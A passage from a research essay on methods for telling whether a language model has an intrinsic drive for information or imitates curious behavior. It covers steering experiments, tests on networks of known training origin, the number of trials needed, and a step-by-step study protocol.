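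*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is a good model for this. The researchers contrasted two sets of questions: those on which Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was much more confident in its best answer than in declining to answer, and those on which it was not. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, even though it was now answering many it would otherwise have declined. So steering mainly changed whether the model chose to answer, with little effect on its competence.

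Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) ran the closest existing intervention on exploration in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*. They asked five small open models to list as many animals as possible. The models tended to name several related animals, such as sea animals, before switching to another category. A model was more likely to switch when fewer of its 25 most active concepts were animals from the current category that it hadn't yet named. The researchers also found directions that became active before and during switches, and steering along them raised or lowered the rate of switching. But a model that switches from sharks to cows learns nothing new about the world, and switching helps it follow the instruction to name many animals. Steering changed how the models searched their own knowledge, and that isn't yet evidence about curiosity.

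If a similar intervention on the estimate of information removed a model's preference for the drawer, this would show that the estimate helps cause the choice. But a model that computes the estimate to portray a curious character would also lose the preference. The researcher can narrow down the explanations by also ordering the model to gather information.

| Free preference for information | Information gathering when ordered | Other abilities | Likely effect of the intervention |
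|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Lost | Intact | It removed the estimate |
| Lost | Intact | Intact | It removed what gives the estimate weight in free choices |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | It damaged the model |

The result in the middle row would be the best evidence for a drive, particularly if the same intervention worked for the inventor, the cook and the clerk. If it worked only for the inventor, it probably removed part of that character. The last row resembles the result Pan and colleagues got when they switched off the uncertainty component in the larger Llama model.

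Failed interventions are harder to interpret. Okcu and colleagues found a signal that predicted how settled a model was on its next move (rank correlation 0.77), but they could not use it to steer the model reliably to a different move. Skipping one part of a layer changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, but without targeting a particular move. They warn that the signal may still matter, since they changed only certain layers and directions and had no steering direction known to work in that model. A curiosity study should therefore include a positive control, such as steering a preference that the prompt has just created. It should also steer along random directions of the same size to measure general damage.

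Asvin G. and Lindsey show why decoding a quantity isn't enough. In their experiments, the model's internal activity clearly tracked how uncertain its next word was, but steering this signal hardly changed the uncertainty. Steering another signal, which tracked how surprising the latest word had been, did change the uncertainty. Since this second signal tracked surprise about text and affected confidence, it is at most a starting point for finding a signal that makes a model seek surprises.

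Even a successful intervention may not reproduce anything the model normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that interventions with the same effect on behavior need not identify a unique internal representation. To check this, the researcher can copy the model's internal activity from a real session in which the drawer offered little information into one in which it offers a lot. If this has the same effect as steering, the model probably uses something similar without steering.

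### Models of known origin

None of these tests has a known error rate. To measure the error rates, researchers can train small networks, some with an intrinsic reward and others only on records of curious agents. A second team then applies the whole procedure without knowing how each network was trained.

Existing work supplies both kinds of training. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* describes how to train a network across many random environments on an intrinsic reward alone. In the closest work on imitators, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded reinforcement learning algorithms learning many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the record so far. The transformer received no reward during training. On a new task, with its weights fixed, it explored, found which actions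 earned reward, and improved from one attempt to the next. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) follows up on this method and describes it as learning to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Laskin and colleagues trained a network to imitate UCB, the algorithm with an explicit bonus for uncertainty, from records of it playing ten slot machines for 100 trials. The odd-numbered machines were the more rewarding ones 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered machines were in the test. The imitator did nearly as well as UCB. A network trained by reinforcement learning on the payouts handled the original tasks well but not the reversed ones. Anyone who took success in unfamiliar conditions as evidence of a drive would have classified both networks wrongly. The payouts were an external reward, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a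 network trained on an intrinsic reward would have done.

Imitators can also improve on what they imitate. In several mazes, Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned in fewer attempts than the algorithms whose records it was trained on. Keeping only every tenth attempt in the records also produced a faster learner, because each recorded attempt was then a larger improvement on the last. Human writing similarly leaves out dull steps, so a language model that explores more efficiently than people do may still be imitating them.

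For a fair check, the two groups of networks should behave alike during training. The researchers can train one group on information gain, record its choices, and train the other group to predict them. To better resemble a language model, the second group should also learn from records of agents that avoid the unfamiliar, with a header on each record that identifies the type of agent. The researchers could then train some networks in this group further on an intrinsic reward, as an assistant might be trained after learning from text.

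Suppose the researchers train 20 networks, using a coin flip to decide whether each is trained with reward or by imitation. Guessing would identify 15 or more correctly only 2% of the time. The rate of each kind of error matters more than the total number of errors. If the procedure reports a drive in 90% of the reward-trained networks and 20% of the imitators, a positive report is 4.5 times as likely for a reward-trained network as for an imitator. If a language model's prior probability of having a drive is 0.20, a positive report would raise it to 0.53. This calculation assumes that the error rates carry over from small networks to large language models, and they may not.

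The training labels may not show which networks have a drive. A network that perfectly imitates an information seeker might use the same internal process, and so could have a drive in the minimal sense even though it was never rewarded for learning. If the procedure fails to separate the two networks, it has failed to identify how they were trained, but it may be right that they work alike. The researchers should therefore also compare the networks' internal processes before counting the result as an error.

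### How many trials are enough

Suppose the drive hypothesis predicts that a model will choose the informative option on 70% of critical trials, and the imitation hypothesis predicts 30%. Each informative choice multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of a drive by 0.7/0.3, and each other choice multiplies it by 0.3/0.7. If the 70% figure is right, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of (0.7 − 0.3) × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.339 per trial. Since ln 100 = 4.61, reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 14 independent trials on average. With predictions of 55% and 45%, the average growth is only 0.020 per trial, and reaching the same ratio takes about 230 trials.

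These figures are averages, so many experiments of that size will not reach a ratio of 100. At the 70% rate, the chance of reaching it is only 58% with 14 trials but 92% with 30. For the closer predictions, about 520 trials would give a 90% chance.

Adding trials is a poor substitute for finding trials on which the drive and imitation models' predictions differ more. Suppose the drive model predicts that the informative option will be chosen 55% of the time, and the imitation model predicts 45%. If the imitation model's prediction is ten percentage points too low, an imitator will actually choose that option 55% of the time, and 230 trials will on average produce a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of a drive that doesn't exist. If the predictions were instead 70% and 30%, the same error would mean a true rate of 40%, and the evidence would still favor imitation.

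The trials also have to be independent. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to give work to, in 30 runs of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, sometimes even though it was the worse choice. The 1,500 choices therefore provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones would. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times, but on only ten configurations of the potion task, and each model's runs varied little. The simplest remedy is to generate a new environment for every critical trial and use only one choice from it.

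### A complete protocol

A full study could use an open model with published checkpoints and proceed as follows.

1. Register the curiosity formulas, the imitation predictors, the headers and the rules for excluding answers.
2. Run the procedure on small networks of known origin. Drop any test that can't distinguish them, and use the measured error rates for the remaining tests.
3. Generate two-option environments with invented names and rules. A program writes each log, and the prompt lists only the available actions and states that the session ends after one choice.
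4. Order the model to learn as much as possible in a separate set of these environments. Keep the types of environment in which it chooses the informative option at least 90% of the time.
5. Select 30 critical trials on which the curiosity formula gives the informative option at least 70% and the imitation predictors give it at most 30%. Confirm the selection with a second base model and a new group of people. Add 30 trials on which both explanations favor the informative option.
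6. Give all 60 trials to four checkpoints, each with three characters and with no character. This takes 960 prompts. Shuffle the labels and the order of the options, and record the probability of each option as well as one sampled choice.
7. Repeat the main comparison in the Little Alchemy with invented families and in a maze of rooms, without changing the formula.
8. Find the internal direction on one set of environments and steer along it on another. Include random directions, a positive control, and tests of prediction, ordinary reasoning and ordered information gathering.

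The case for a drive would be strong if the model chose the informative option on about 70% of critical trials in all three tasks, kept doing so when it was equally in character, and lost only this free preference when the researchers intervened. Several results would count against a drive:

- The model chooses the informative option on 30% or fewer of the critical trials, although it finds that option easily when ordered to.
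- Its preference disappears when invented names replace familiar ones, and it still passes the competence check.
- The base model already has the same preference with a header about an AI assistant, and post-training only sharpens it.
- The preference follows the described character, even when both options suit the role equally well.
- The model stops choosing the informative option once the prompt makes clear that the information has no further use.
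- Removing the estimate of information leaves the preference unchanged, although the positive control works. This would count against a drive for information gain in particular, since a cruder signal of unfamiliarity could still cause the choices.
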